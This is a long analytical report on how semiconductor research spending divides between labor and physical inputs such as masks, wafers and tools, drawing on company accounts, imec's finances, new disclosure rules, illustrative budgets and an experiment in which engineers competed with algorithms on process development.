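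Stock awards matter more in the United States. They were 9.5% of chip research costs in the 2022 survey, down from 10.6% in 2020. If their cost in 2022 had been twice as high and nothing else had changed, the labor share would have risen from 64% to 67%:

(31.4 + 4.7) / (49.3 + 4.7) = 0.67

A long boom in share prices could thus add a few points, mostly after a delay. The effect would be larger at a firm that pays a large part of its salaries in shares. US companies commonly publish how much of their research expense is stock awards, so analysts can subtract that amount even where cash wages are unknown.

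Share awards have little effect on the comparison between the two foundries that disclose breakdowns. X-FAB has no share-based pay. At SMIC, awards to research staff fell from 1.7% of research spending to 0.9% in 2025.

### Bonuses linked to profits

Cash bonuses can change labor's share of research costs faster than stock awards can, because companies often tie bonuses to the current year's profits. TSMC's profit-sharing bonus rose 47% in 2025 to NT$103.1 billion, which was 26% of its employee costs. If research staff receive bonuses in the same proportion and pay is 46% of research costs, leaving out the bonuses would lower the labor share to 39%. Both conditions are assumptions. Still, a profitable year may easily add several points to the share without any change in the number of engineers or wafers.

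Average pay at SK hynix rose 58% in 2025, from 117 million won to 185 million won, as Financial News' *Average Salary at SK hynix Soars to 185 Million Won* (2026) reported from the company's annual filing. The newspaper linked the increase to a surge in earnings. Average pay at Samsung Electronics was 158 million won.

Those figures make a rough calculation possible. Suppose pay in research rose as fast as the company average and SK hynix neither reduced its research workforce nor cut its other research spending. A 58% rise in pay must then fit within the 35% rise in total research costs that The Korea Times reported. Pay can therefore have been no more than 60% of research costs in 2024:

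0.35 / 0.58 = 0.60

If labor had made up 40% of research spending in 2024, the pay rise alone would have lifted its share to 47% in 2025, even though other research spending also rose by about a fifth. These figures are limits and examples, not estimates of SK hynix's actual share. The company may have hired more research staff, and their bonuses may have been smaller or larger than their colleagues'.

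Bonuses tied to profits raise labor's share of research spending in a boom year, so that share can overstate how much of the research effort is people's work. It still correctly measures what the company paid them that year. A company that replaced its engineers with software in such a year would save their bonuses as well as their salaries, unless it shared the profits with someone else.

### What companies will soon have to publish

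A new US accounting rule should make it much easier to find how much of a company's research expense is pay. Accounting Standards Update 2024-03, issued by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, requires public companies to break down the main expense lines in their income statements. A company with a research line will have to disclose how much of it is employee compensation, depreciation, amortization of intangible assets and purchases of inventory.

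The update applies to annual reports for financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, and to quarterly reports in financial years that begin after 15 December 2027. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA should publish their first annual breakdowns in early 2028. Micron's financial year starts around September, so its first should come in the autumn of 2028.

Employee compensation under this rule includes stock awards as well as cash pay and benefits. That makes it close to the labor share used here, although it excludes payments to agencies for temporary staff. Readers could then compare NVIDIA with Micron directly, instead of inferring the difference from what each company says about its growth. They could also check whether the fabless firms' labor share is near the 70% to 80% that the survey arithmetic suggests.

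Physical costs will remain less clear. Depreciation will have its own figure, but masks, prototype wafers and rented computing may all go into a remainder that the company only has to describe in words. Some wafers might appear under purchases of inventory. A company can also keep machines shared by research and production under cost of sales, and the research breakdown will then omit much of their cost.

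The international standard, IFRS 18, takes effect for financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027, and companies can adopt it early. X-FAB had not adopted it in its 2025 accounts and was still working out how it would affect them. Under the standard, a company that groups expenses by purpose, such as research or sales, must disclose its total employee benefits, depreciation, amortization, inventory write-downs and impairments (reductions in the recorded value of assets). It must also show how much of each total belongs to each operating expense line.

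At TSMC, this should replace the range of 24% to 65% with a single figure, as long as the company keeps reporting research as a separate expense. A company that merges research with administration would have to disclose only the combined pay. IFRS 18 also lets companies report costs that they added to the value of an asset during the year, provided they explain this. If a company capitalises development work, its pay figure may therefore include wages not yet counted as research expense.

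IFRS 18 requires comparative figures for the previous year, so a company that first applies it in 2027 will also publish its 2026 pay breakdown. US companies can choose to apply their new rule only to future years, so some may publish just one year of figures at first. Bonuses changed so much in 2025 that the first year's figure could be a poor guide to a company's usual labor share.

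## What research consortia and public pilot lines spend

A research centre that makes no chips of its own mostly avoids having to divide shared machines between research and production. The best-documented example is imec, a non-profit centre in Leuven, Belgium, where TSMC, Samsung, Intel and their suppliers work together on future manufacturing processes. Pay made up 38% of its costs in 2025, well below the 64% labor share in the US survey and close to SMIC's 34%.

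### imec's costs in 2025

The amounts below cover the whole imec group. imec's *Annual and sustainability report 2025* explains the reasons for most of them, and older imec accounts give more detail on what each line contains.

| imec, 2025 | € million | Share | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 426.1 | 38.0% | Staff on imec's payroll |
| Services and other goods | 319.0 | 28.5% | Maintenance, electricity, computing, agency staff, scholarships |
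| Materials and consumables | 257.8 | 23.0% | Wafers, gases, chemicals, spare parts |
| Depreciation, write-offs and provisions | 106.6 | 9.5% | Tools and buildings |
| Other | 11.2 | 1.0% | Taxes and, probably, a write-down on a building due for demolition |
| **Total** | **1,120.7** | **100%** | |

Materials and depreciation make up the physical share, which is 33% of costs. Another 29% is unclassified, almost all of it services. Excluding unclassified costs, labor is 54% of the remainder, compared with about 80% in the US survey. The gap between imec and US chip companies therefore doesn't depend on how services are classified.

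Pay was also 38% of imec's €993 million in costs in 2024. In 2025 the number of people on the payroll grew by 12%, from 3,174 to 3,564, and spending on materials grew by 10%. imec attributes the rise in materials spending partly to more "lot turns", meaning that it processed more wafer batches in its cleanroom.

Besides process development, this spending covers imec's work on software, medical sensors and wireless chips, its support for start-ups, and a service called IC-Link that takes other companies' designs through prototyping and manufacture. Software research uses few wafers, so the labor share of imec's process development alone is probably lower than 38%. IC-Link may have the opposite effect, because any chips imec buys for its customers would raise its spending on materials without being part of its research.

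### Counting purchases instead of depreciation

imec is in the middle of a large expansion, and depreciation lags behind what it spends on tools. Its 2025 results list €272.8 million of "acquisitions", a term that could also mean buying shares in other companies. The 2023 accounts settle the meaning. imec listed €134.8 million of acquisitions that year, and imec (2024) gives the same sum as the amount it invested, in a passage about tangible fixed assets such as tools and buildings.

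The 2025 figure is less certain, because the annual report's text puts investment in property, plant and equipment at only €178.3 million. But the balance sheet supports the larger number. Tangible assets grew by €162.2 million after €105.4 million of depreciation, so imec must have added about €268 million.

Replacing the depreciation line with acquisitions lowers the pay share to 33%:

426.1 / (1,120.7 − 106.6 + 272.8) = 0.33

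With the smaller investment figure, it would be 36%.

| | Pay share, with depreciation | Pay share, with purchases | Purchases as a multiple of depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 35% | 36% | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 37% | 36% | 1.3 |
| 2025 | 38% | 33% | 2.6 |

Imec's spending was shifting towards tools, although its ordinary accounts alone would suggest that its research had become more dependent on people. The accounts will soon start to reflect the shift. At the end of 2025, imec had €182 million of research equipment on its books that it had not yet put into service, and it expected to start using all of it in 2026. Spread over five years, that equipment alone would add €36 million a year to depreciation.

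The ordinary pay share rose between 2022 and 2023 for a different reason. Belgian law ties wages to consumer prices, and this indexation raised pay by 11% in 2023. If it applied to the whole payroll, pay without it would have been 35% of costs that year, about the same as in 2022.

Another distortion comes from how quickly imec writes off its tools. According to the National Bank of Belgium's *Geconsolideerde jaarrekening*, the consolidated accounts that imec's Belgian association filed for 2020, the association writes off scientific equipment over three or five years. Micron writes off production equipment over seven. By the end of 2020, the association had written off 81% of the €1.08 billion its machinery had cost. A fully written-off tool can keep processing wafers for years without adding to depreciation, so in a year of low investment, imec's accounts could make its research look less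 dependent on machines than it is.

Unlike Micron, imec records the full depreciation on tools that government grants helped pay for and shows the grants separately as financial income. It also counts a tax break on researchers' wages, worth €37.1 million in 2025, as income instead of subtracting it from pay costs. Subtracting it would lower the pay share from 38% to 36%.

### People who are not on the payroll

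imec describes itself as a group of more than 6,500 experts, but its payroll has only 3,564 people. The other 2,900 or so probably include engineers from partner companies, doctoral researchers, agency staff and members of affiliated university groups.

Engineers from partner companies, whom imec calls industrial residents, are the hardest to account for. They work in teams with imec's researchers, but their employers presumably still pay them. According to the trade magazine Compound Semiconductor, imec's 2,086 people in 2013 included 383 industrial residents and 289 doctoral researchers. Excluding the doctoral researchers, there were 27 residents for every 100 other people.

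If the ratio of residents to payroll staff were still the same, imec would now have about 960 residents. At imec's average cost of about €120,000 per employee, they would add €115 million to the cost of the work and raise the labor share to 44%:

(426 + 115) / (1,121 + 115) = 0.44

The ratio is more than ten years old, so the result is only a rough guide. If imec paid none of the 2,900 people and each cost as much as an imec employee, the labor share would be 53%. This upper limit is certainly too high, because imec already pays for some of them under services.

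imec's services costs also include agency staff. They cover temporary staff and what imec calls its "flex forces", which it describes as a significant part of the workforce. imec doesn't publish the total cost of flex forces, but they accounted for €5.2 million, or 15%, of the €34.7 million rise in services costs in 2023. If they also made up 15% of all services costs in 2025, they would have cost €48 million, and counting that as labor would raise the labor share from 38% to 42%.

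The services line also includes scholarships for doctoral researchers, which are likewise payments to people. But it includes a lot of physical spending too. Electricity was the largest single cause of the increase in 2023, and maintenance rose by €10.7 million in 2025. Counting all services as labor would be as misleading as counting none of them.

### Tools that suppliers provide in kind

Equipment makers want their machines in imec's cleanroom because their customers develop new processes there. They often supply tools partly in exchange for research, which could make imec's equipment look cheaper than it is.

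The National Bank of Belgium filing describes how imec's Belgian association records these "in kind" contracts. Under them, imec buys tools, materials or software and also owes the supplier research, training or access to its programmes. Suppose a supplier delivers a €20 million tool, and imec pays €12 million in cash and provides €8 million of research in return. imec would record a €20 million tool and recognise the €8 million as revenue as it does the research. The barter should therefore appear in imec's costs at the price the two sides agreed.

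In-kind contracts brought in €121 million in 2020, 18.5% of the association's total revenue. The association had more than 100 joint development programmes with suppliers, and its equipment included an ASML scanner worth €130 million. The whole group's in-kind revenue was €119 million in 2025, about 10% of its operating income. In-kind revenue has hardly grown while the rest of imec has, so it probably distorts the recent accounts less than the older ones.

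The price recorded in a barter remains a weakness, because both sides can agree on a high list price or a generous discount without changing how much cash they exchange. Their choice would raise or lower imec's recorded equipment costs and revenue together.

Tools that suppliers lend imec free of charge may not appear in its costs, because imec neither buys nor leases them. One possible example is the prototype of ASML's newest type of lithography machine, which chipmakers can try at a laboratory that imec and ASML share in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands. If ASML owns the machine, most of its cost falls outside imec's accounts. According to imec, the German optics company ZEISS is also investing in imec's pilot line, but the form of that investment is not public.

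Some of the corrections raise the labor share and others lower it. The last row of this table is calculated as if suppliers lent imec tools that depreciate by €100 million a year, a figure invented to show how much such loans could matter.

| Cumulative change to the 2025 accounts | Labor share |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Add agency staff, at 15% of services | 42% |
| Add visiting engineers, at the 2013 ratio | 48% |
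| Count purchases instead of depreciation | 42% |
| Add €100 million of borrowed tools | 39% |

These results are all between 38% and 48%, and the range for SMIC was 34% to 46%. SMIC and imec differ in country, wages, ownership and accounting rules, so the overlap is fairly good evidence that people account for less than half the cost of developing a chip process. The evidence is weaker for American companies, whose engineers earn more. If imec's staff cost twice as much per person and nothing else changed, its published pay share would be 55%.

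### The NanoIC pilot line

Most of imec's current expansion is for NanoIC, a pilot line for processes beyond the "2-nanometre" generation, the industry's name for its newest chips. When imec announced the line in May 2024, it put the cost at €2.5 billion, with €1.4 billion from public funds and €1.1 billion from companies, including ASML. In July 2023, Flanders had signed a letter of intent to invest up to €750 million in expanding the cleanroom, according to imec's *Annual & Sustainability report 2023* (2024).

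The public funders are paying for both buying and operating the line, but the announced totals don't separate the two. The €2.5 billion therefore can't be compared directly with imec's yearly equipment purchases, because not all of it is for tools.

imec and the Chips Joint Undertaking, the EU body that funds such projects, signed the grant in 2025. In February 2026, imec opened a 2,000-square-metre extension to its cleanroom. *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC* (2026) reports that it planned to start building another 4,000 square metres soon. ASML was due to deliver its High NA scanner, which prints finer patterns than earlier EUV machines, in mid-March. imec expected to install it in the second quarter.

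NanoIC will add more than 100 tools over five years, most of them at imec and the rest at partner sites in France, Germany, Finland, Romania and Ireland. Imec has also started a recruitment programme for NanoIC, but the new tools could still lower labor's share of its spending for several years, because imec has to pay for a machine before engineers can run experiments on it.

This spending can be uneven. In 2024 Flanders put €187.6 million of capital into the subsidiary that holds the project, and in 2025 the subsidiary borrowed €58 million to cover its planned cash needs. imec has also received advances for work that will continue until 2029, so some of the money in its accounts arrived years before the tools it will pay for.

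### Albany, the US national centre and Japan

The closest American equivalent to imec's cleanroom is the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York, which the state-backed non-profit NY CREATES runs with partners including IBM. In December 2023, New York State announced a $10 billion programme there. The state promised $1 billion for a new building and a High NA scanner, and companies were to contribute the other $9 billion. The state's share would therefore go almost entirely to the building and equipment, but the announcement doesn't show how much of the companies' share would pay for engineers.

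It did promise at least 700 new permanent jobs. At an illustrative $200,000 per job per year, ten years of pay would total $1.4 billion, more than the state's whole contribution. The budget covers a building and a scanner and doesn't show that pay.

Albany also became the first site of the National Semiconductor Technology Center, which Congress created through the CHIPS Act of 2022. Its non-profit operator, Natcast, chose Albany in 2024 for an EUV research facility that was expected to receive $825 million in federal money. But in August 2025 the US Department of Commerce declared its agreement with Natcast invalid and moved to take back up to $7.4 billion. The centre's original budget was a plan that the government abandoned, so it isn't evidence of what such a centre spends on staff and tools.

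Japan's largest program supports Rapidus, which is building an advanced foundry in Hokkaido. For the 2025 financial year, the government approved up to ¥675.5 billion for wafer processing and ¥127 billion for packaging (connecting and enclosing finished chips). Because these amounts are divided by manufacturing stage, and each can cover both equipment and engineers, the share spent on labor can't be calculated from them.

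### An older consortium: SEMATECH

A group of American chipmakers founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve US chip manufacturing. In its early years it spent about $200 million a year, and the Defense Department and the member companies each provided about half. Like imec, SEMATECH had visiting staff. Many of its engineers were on temporary assignment from member companies, so a labor share calculated from its budget would depend on how the budget counted their salaries.

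SEMATECH had planned to develop processes mainly in its own fab in Austin, Texas, but it soon moved much of its budget to contracts with equipment makers. These contracts count as purchases even when they pay for the suppliers' engineers, so labor's share of the consortium's spending could fall sharply even if just as many engineers worked on its projects.

### Why announcements make equipment look larger

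A government usually announces a pilot line when it agrees to pay for the building and the first tools. Salaries, gases, electricity and repairs come later, in yearly budgets that attract less attention. An invented pilot line shows how much this can matter:

| Invented pilot line, € million | Announced | Spent over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and building | 700 | 700 |
| Pay | 0 | 560 |
| Materials, electricity and maintenance | 0 | 490 |
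| **Total** | **700** | **1,750** |
| **Share for tools and building** | **100%** | **40%** |

Staff account for 32% of the money over seven years, although the announcement gives the impression that they cost nothing. The equipment share would be higher if the line needed replacement tools during that time.

Flanders' regular grants to imec can also add up to more than its one-off funding for the cleanroom. It has promised up to €750 million for the cleanroom, while its regular grant was €160 million in 2025 and would total about €800 million over five years at that level. Part of the regular grant can also go to investments, so these figures don't fully separate spending on tools from running costs.

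Companies also pay for much of the day-to-day research. Contracts and other sales brought in €846 million in 2025, or 70% of imec's operating income. Even in that year of heavy investment, asset purchases made up only 21% of imec's costs when counted in place of depreciation.

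## Estimates built up from the prices of masks, wafers and tools

To estimate how the money divides within a single chip or manufacturing process, an analyst can list the engineers, masks, wafers and machines it needs, multiply each quantity by its price, and compare the total with the wage bill. Company accounts can't show this division because they combine many projects.

In the two invented examples below, pay comes to 61% of the cost of designing an advanced chip and 42% of the cost of developing a process. The process figure is much less certain because it ranges from 28% to 71% depending on the number of test wafers, which companies rarely publish.

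### Current prices

A mask set costs over $1 million for a 28-nanometre process, over $10 million at 7 nanometres and about $40 million at 3 nanometres, according to *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm made the estimate when 3-nanometre production was just beginning, so customers may pay less now.

Published prices for shared runs allow a rough check on the 7-nanometre figure. *Prototyping & Fabrication Services*, from Europractice, a European service that books prototype runs, lists a university price of €23,840 for each extra square millimetre on a TSMC 7-nanometre run. A standard mask can print at most 858 square millimetres at once. At the university rate, that whole area would sell for about €20 million, or $23 million. (Conversions use $1.14 to the euro, the rate implied by ASML's sales figures in LaPedus (2026), *ASML posts results;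 Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*.) That sum would also have to cover wafers, handling and unsold space, so a mask set costing somewhat over $10 million is believable.

Wafer prices come from unofficial press reports, which agree on the price of a 2-nanometre wafer but not on that of a 3-nanometre wafer. TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025) puts a 3-nanometre wafer at $25,000 to $27,000. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites another report that puts it at about $20,000, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives $18,500. Tom's Hardware adds that the price depends on the customer and the volume, which could explain some of the disagreement.

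Shared runs have official prices. For 2026, Europractice lists GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process at €27,500 per square millimetre, with a minimum order of four square millimetres, or €110,000. X-FAB's cheapest 180-nanometre process costs €891 per square millimetre, with a minimum order of ten, or about €8,900. In the United States, Muse Semiconductor's *TSMC University FinFET Program* charges $75,000 for four square millimetres at 16 nanometres.

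The price of an order falls more slowly than the number of wafers. The Norwegian institute SINTEF charges €114,500 for 12 wafers made with its process for tiny mechanical devices and €52,000 for three, so a quarter of the wafers costs 45% as much. Timing can be a bigger problem than price, since Europractice lists only two deadlines for TSMC's 7-nanometre runs in 2026.

EUV scanners are the most expensive machines in a fab. The standard model costs $200 million and the High NA model $400 million, according to *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* (Reuters, in The Business Times, September 2026). ASML gave a price of about €350 million for High NA, according to *ASML's High-NA chipmaking tool will cost $380 million* (Tom's Hardware), and the Taipei Times (2024) reported the same figure.

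ASML's accounts support the High NA price but suggest that $200 million is too low for a new standard scanner. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its annual report for 2025, shows that High NA sales rose by €0.7 billion when the company sold four systems instead of two, or about €350 million per extra system. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts all EUV system sales at €11.6 billion. Subtracting four High NA systems at that price leaves €10.2 billion for 44 standard scanners, an average of €232 million, or about $264 million. In July 2026 ASML was looking to raise the price of standard scanners, according to Shilov (2026) in *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools*.

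| Item | Price | Date | Source | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask set, 3 nm | About $40 million | Start of 3 nm production | SemiAnalysis | Analyst's estimate |
| Wafer, 2 nm | About $30,000 | October 2025 | TechNode | Unofficial press report |
| Wafer, 3 nm | $18,500 to $27,000 | To October 2025 | Tom's Hardware, TechNode | Unofficial press reports |
| Shared run, 12 nm, 4 mm² | €110,000 | 2026 | Europractice | Published price |
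| Shared run, 7 nm, 2 mm², universities | €49,050 | Undated | Europractice | Published price |
| Standard EUV scanner | $200 million | September 2026 | The Business Times | Press report |
| Standard EUV scanner | About €232 million | 2025 | ASML, Quartr | Calculated from sales |
| High NA scanner | About €350 million | 2024 | Tom's Hardware | Company statement |
| High NA scanner | $400 million | September 2026 | The Business Times | Press report |

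### Illustration: designing one advanced chip

This estimate uses an invented fabless company that designs a large chip for a 3-nanometre process. In Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?*, Marc Swinnen of the design-software company Ansys says a new Apple chip takes 18 months and hundreds of designers. The invented company's team has 300 people and takes two years, or 600 person-years. Each person-year costs $335,000, the average labor cost per US chip research employee in 2021.

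Public prices for design software are hard to find, so the example assumes $50,000 per person-year, plus $40,000 for computing. A mask set costs $40 million and 50 prototype wafers cost $20,000 each.

The first chips turn out to have a faulty transistor layout, so the company needs a respin (a second tape-out to fix the fault). The respin requires a complete new mask set, another 50 wafers and 60 more person-years.

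| Illustration, $ million | First tape-out | Respin | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 201.0 | 20.1 | 221.1 | 61% |
| Design software | 30.0 | 3.0 | 33.0 | 9% |
| Computing | 24.0 | 2.4 | 26.4 | 7% |
| Masks | 40.0 | 40.0 | 80.0 | 22% |
| Prototype wafers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1% |
| **Total** | **296.0** | **66.5** | **362.5** | **100%** |

Pay is 68% of the cost up to the first tape-out but only 30% of the cost of the respin. Even a tenfold error in the price of prototype wafers would change pay's share by only about three percentage points. The respin may also delay sales, a cost that doesn't appear in a research budget. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* puts the cost of a three-month delay in the billions of dollars for the makers of AI chips.

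The labor share depends heavily on the size of the team because the masks cost the same however many people design the chip. Halving the person-years, software and computing lowers the labor share to 50%, and doubling them raises it to 69%. Halving the price of masks also raises it to 69%.

Design software affects the labor share less. Nick Ilyadis of the chip company Achronix told Semiconductor Engineering that updated tools may cost 25% more with each generation. Such an increase would lower the labor share in the example by about one point. That fits Swinnen's claim that the cost of these tools is "never a key consideration", though his own company sells them.

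Computing could take up much more of the budget. Frank Schirrmeister of Arteris, which sells ready-made circuit blocks, points out that AI features in design software make it easy to try more versions of a design, and that each trial uses computing time. If computing cost four times as much in the example, the labor share would fall from 61% to 50% with spending on engineers unchanged.

Pay makes up most of the cost of a small chip on an older process. Suppose 20 people spend 18 months on a 28-nanometre chip, with the same costs per person-year, and buy ten square millimetres on a shared GlobalFoundries run. At Europractice's standard price, the run costs about $142,000 and the whole project costs $12.9 million, of which 78% is pay. A second run would add only about 1% to the total, not counting the engineers' time.

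### The $725 million chip and its critics

The best-known estimates of design costs come from International Business Strategies (IBS), a consulting firm. IBS put the cost of designing a fairly large 2-nanometre chip at $725 million, according to Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*.

| IBS estimate for a 2 nm chip | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 314 | 43% |
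| Verification | 154 | 21% |
| Everything else | 257 | 35% |
| **Total** | **725** | **100%** |

These categories don't separate pay from physical inputs. Software development is mostly labor, but verification also needs servers and emulators (machines that imitate a chip before it is made). Schirrmeister questions how much of this equipment and software IBS counted. A $40 million mask set would be less than 6% of the total.

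The worked example's total of $362.5 million leaves out the programs that will run on the chip. The IBS estimate without software is fairly close, at $411 million. If the invented company also spent $200 million on programmers' pay, its labor share would rise from 61% to 75%, within the 70% to 80% range estimated from survey data for fabless firms.

Critics say IBS's estimates are far above what most projects cost. Shilov points out that the estimates are for a company with no existing designs that develops everything itself. Most start-ups license what they can, and large companies already own many tested circuit blocks. When projections for the most advanced chips had reached $300 million, Design & Reuse's *How Much Will That Chip Cost?* also described real costs as "generally much lower".

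IBS has also lowered its estimates over time. Semiconductor Engineering compared the firm's 2014 and 2018 charts and found that the estimate for a chip at 16 or 14 nanometres had fallen from about $310 million to $106 million, and the estimate for one at 28 nanometres from about $85 million to $51 million. Part of the decline may reflect a real fall in costs, because design gets cheaper as engineers learn a process. Semiconductor Engineering calculated that a similar discount would cut IBS's 2018 estimate for a 5-nanometre chip from $542 million to about $280 million.

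Ilyadis says that Innovium, a start-up later bought by the chip company Marvell, built its first chip with $150 million from investors. That is only a crude measure of design cost, because the money also paid for other things. Even so, Semiconductor Engineering concludes that IBS's figures are the right order of magnitude for the most advanced designs, and Shilov notes that the largest companies can spend billions on a family of products.

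If IBS overstates the amount of new engineering, it probably overstates labor's share too. Reusing old designs saves engineers' time, but each new chip still needs its own masks. Arm, which designs processor circuits, describes a customer that saved 80 engineering years by starting from Arm's designs. At $335,000 per engineering year, that is about $27 million of pay. The customer presumably paid Arm a licence fee, so some spending on labor became an unclassified purchase.

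### Illustration: developing a manufacturing process

A hypothetical chipmaker employs 2,000 engineers and technicians, at $335,000 each per year, to develop a 2-nanometre process. It runs 5,000 test wafers a month, with materials, electricity and maintenance costing an assumed $4,000 per wafer. It also buys three mask sets a year for its test chips, at the 3-nanometre price because there is no firm figure for 2 nanometres.

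The cost of the machines comes from another IBS estimate. A 2-nanometre fab that can start 50,000 wafers a month costs about $28 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. The chipmaker uses a tenth of that capacity, so its share of the fab is $2.8 billion, or $560 million of depreciation a year over five years.

| Illustration, yearly cost | $ million | Share |
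|---|---|---|
| Pay | 670 | 42% |
| Depreciation on tools and buildings | 560 | 35% |
| Materials, electricity and maintenance | 240 | 15% |
| Masks | 120 | 8% |
| **Total** | **1,590** | **100%** |

A labor share of 42% is within the adjusted ranges for SMIC and imec, but this is weak support because the example uses American pay. If each employee cost half as much and nothing else changed, the share would be 27%.

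### How wafers and tools change the result

Running fewer test wafers may lower the charge for machines on a borrowed production line, but not on a company's own pilot line.

| Change to the process example | Yearly cost, $ million | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,590 | 42% |
| 1,000 wafers a month, tool charge falls in proportion | 950 | 71% |
| 2,500 wafers a month, tool charge falls in proportion | 1,190 | 56% |
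| 2,500 wafers a month, tool charge stays the same | 1,470 | 46% |
| 10,000 wafers a month, tool charge rises in proportion | 2,390 | 28% |
| Half the tool charge | 1,310 | 51% |
| Twice the tool charge | 2,150 | 31% |
| No tool charge | 1,030 | 65% |
| Half as many mask sets | 1,530 | 44% |

The labor share depends most on the number of wafers, mainly because the charge for machines rises and falls with that number. Halving the number of wafers raises the labor share by 14 points on a borrowed line and by about four on the company's own line, where the change comes from the materials in the wafers.

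The real range for tool charges is at least as wide as the table's. A test wafer can take several times as much machine time as a production wafer, or much less if it goes through only a short loop. Spreading the price of the tools over seven years, as Micron does for production equipment, would make the yearly charge $400 million and the labor share 47%.

New machines are a special case because research may use them for years before production does. Van Gerven (2025) reports in *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* that ASML's first five High NA scanners were all research models and that Intel received two of them. One such scanner at $400 million would add $80 million a year to the invented budget and lower the labor share from 42% to 40%. If the company charged only a tenth of the scanner's cost to research, the share would hardly change.

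In the example, materials and machines cost the company about $13,300 per test wafer. An outside customer paying the reported selling price of $30,000 would spend $1.8 billion on the same 60,000 wafers a year, and the labor share would fall to 26%. The selling price includes the foundry's profit, but it is still a reasonable measure of what a test wafer costs a chipmaker whose fab is full.

Scanner records are a poor way to find the missing wafer numbers. The Business Times reports that Intel has processed more than a million wafers on its High NA tools. If that figure includes every pass through a scanner, one wafer can be counted many times. In the invented project, 5,000 wafers a month with 20 EUV layers each would produce 1.2 million passes a year. Some of the wafers Intel counted may also have been for production rather than research.

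### The cost of a whole process generation

Published totals can at least show whether the invented budget is a reasonable size. The chip-industry analyst Hutcheson (2025) estimates in *The R&D Crisis redux* that the cost of research from the start of a new logic process to its first product tape-out has been growing by almost 30% per generation. If that continues, this research will cost just under $10 billion for the 0.7-nanometre generation. He expects it to cost more than $8 billion even if the industry slows the growth.

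His figures imply a cost for the 2-nanometre generation. Assuming that 1.4, 1 and 0.7 nanometres are the next three generations, and that each costs 30% more than the one before:

10 / 1.3³ ≈ $4.6 billion

At $1.59 billion a year, the invented project would cost $4.8 billion over three years, which is a plausible total. But the total is weak evidence for the project's labor share, because a company with 3,000 staff and 2,500 test wafers a month would spend about $4.6 billion over the same period, with 66% going to pay, compared with 42% in the invented project.

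TSMC's accounts are consistent with a total of this size. The company spent about $8 billion on research in 2025, so a project costing $1.5 billion a year would take up roughly a fifth of its research budget and leave room for the other processes and chip packaging methods it develops at the same time.

A much lower figure, $725 million, also appears in the press. In June 2025, TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per-wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) gave it as the cost of taking the 2-nanometre process from research to mass production. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) gave it as the cost of developing a single chip. Both cited the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. Sims's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* gave it as the cost of building fabs, although IBS estimates that one such fab costs nearly 40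 times as much. The figure is almost certainly IBS's estimate of the cost of designing a chip, which fits TrendForce's description.

Hutcheson's projection may not come true, since the industry has avoided a similar one before. About 20 years ago, he warned that research costs were growing by 12% a year while chip sales grew by 6%, and that research would take up 40% of sales by 2020 if nothing changed. He says the industry avoided this through collaboration, which let companies share the cost of a new process, and mergers, which left fewer companies paying for one. He sees little room for more mergers this time, since TSMC is "really the last stronghold of logic", and suggests more collaboration and subsidies instead.

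## Experiments on whether better analysis saves wafers

The worked example of process development assumed 5,000 test wafers a month, and the labor share depended more on that number than on anything else. If software chose experiments better than engineers do, a company could get the same result with fewer wafers, and its physical spending would fall along with its payroll.

In a simulated contest in 2023, an algorithm that took over from an expert engineer partway through cut testing costs by half. In a later experiment on a real industrial machine, an algorithm saved most of the expert's time but used slightly more wafers than engineers usually do.

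### Engineers against algorithms

In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues turned an etching problem into a game. They all worked for Lam Research, which makes etching machines. Each player had to find a recipe that would etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. A recipe was a set of 11 machine settings, including pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. After each trial, a simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole, and the player won when all six were within tolerance. A random recipe had about one chance in 33,000 of winning.

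Every recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement. Players could send several recipes in one batch, and each batch cost another $1,000 to run the machine.

Three of the players were senior engineers with more than seven years' experience, three were junior engineers with less than one, and three had no relevant experience. They competed against three versions of Bayesian optimization, a method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. The algorithms had no prior information about etching and started from 32 random recipes. Each ran 100 times because chance affected the results.

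| Player | Cost to reach the target |
|---|---|
| Best senior engineer | $105,000 |
| Algorithms alone | Over $105,000 in 287 of 300 runs |
| One algorithm run allowed to continue past $105,000 | $739,000 |
| Best engineer first, then the best algorithm | $52,000 (median) |

The engineers made fast progress at first and then spent heavily on fine adjustments, because correcting one measurement often spoiled another. The algorithms did well at fine adjustment but wasted trials looking for a promising range of settings. Kanarik and colleagues therefore gave the algorithms the best engineer's early results and a narrower range to search.

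The cost depended on when the engineer handed over to the algorithm. At the earliest handover tested, the combination usually cost more than the engineer alone. At the best point it cost about half as much, and Gottscho (2024), a Lam executive who co-wrote the contest paper, reports in *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* that it beat the engineer in 99% of runs. Handing over later than that raised the cost again, because the engineer was paying for trials that gave the algorithm little useful information.

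### From dollars to wafers and days

The engineers sent four recipes per batch on average. At that rate, the winner's $105,000 paid for 84 recipes in 21 batches, or $1,250 per recipe. The algorithms sent one recipe at a time after their random start, so each of those recipes cost $2,000.

Combining the engineer and the algorithm cost $52,000, enough for 26 recipes if the algorithm chose nearly all of them, or 42 if the engineer did. The number of recipes fell by 50% to 70%, so wafer use fell by at least as large a percentage as spending.

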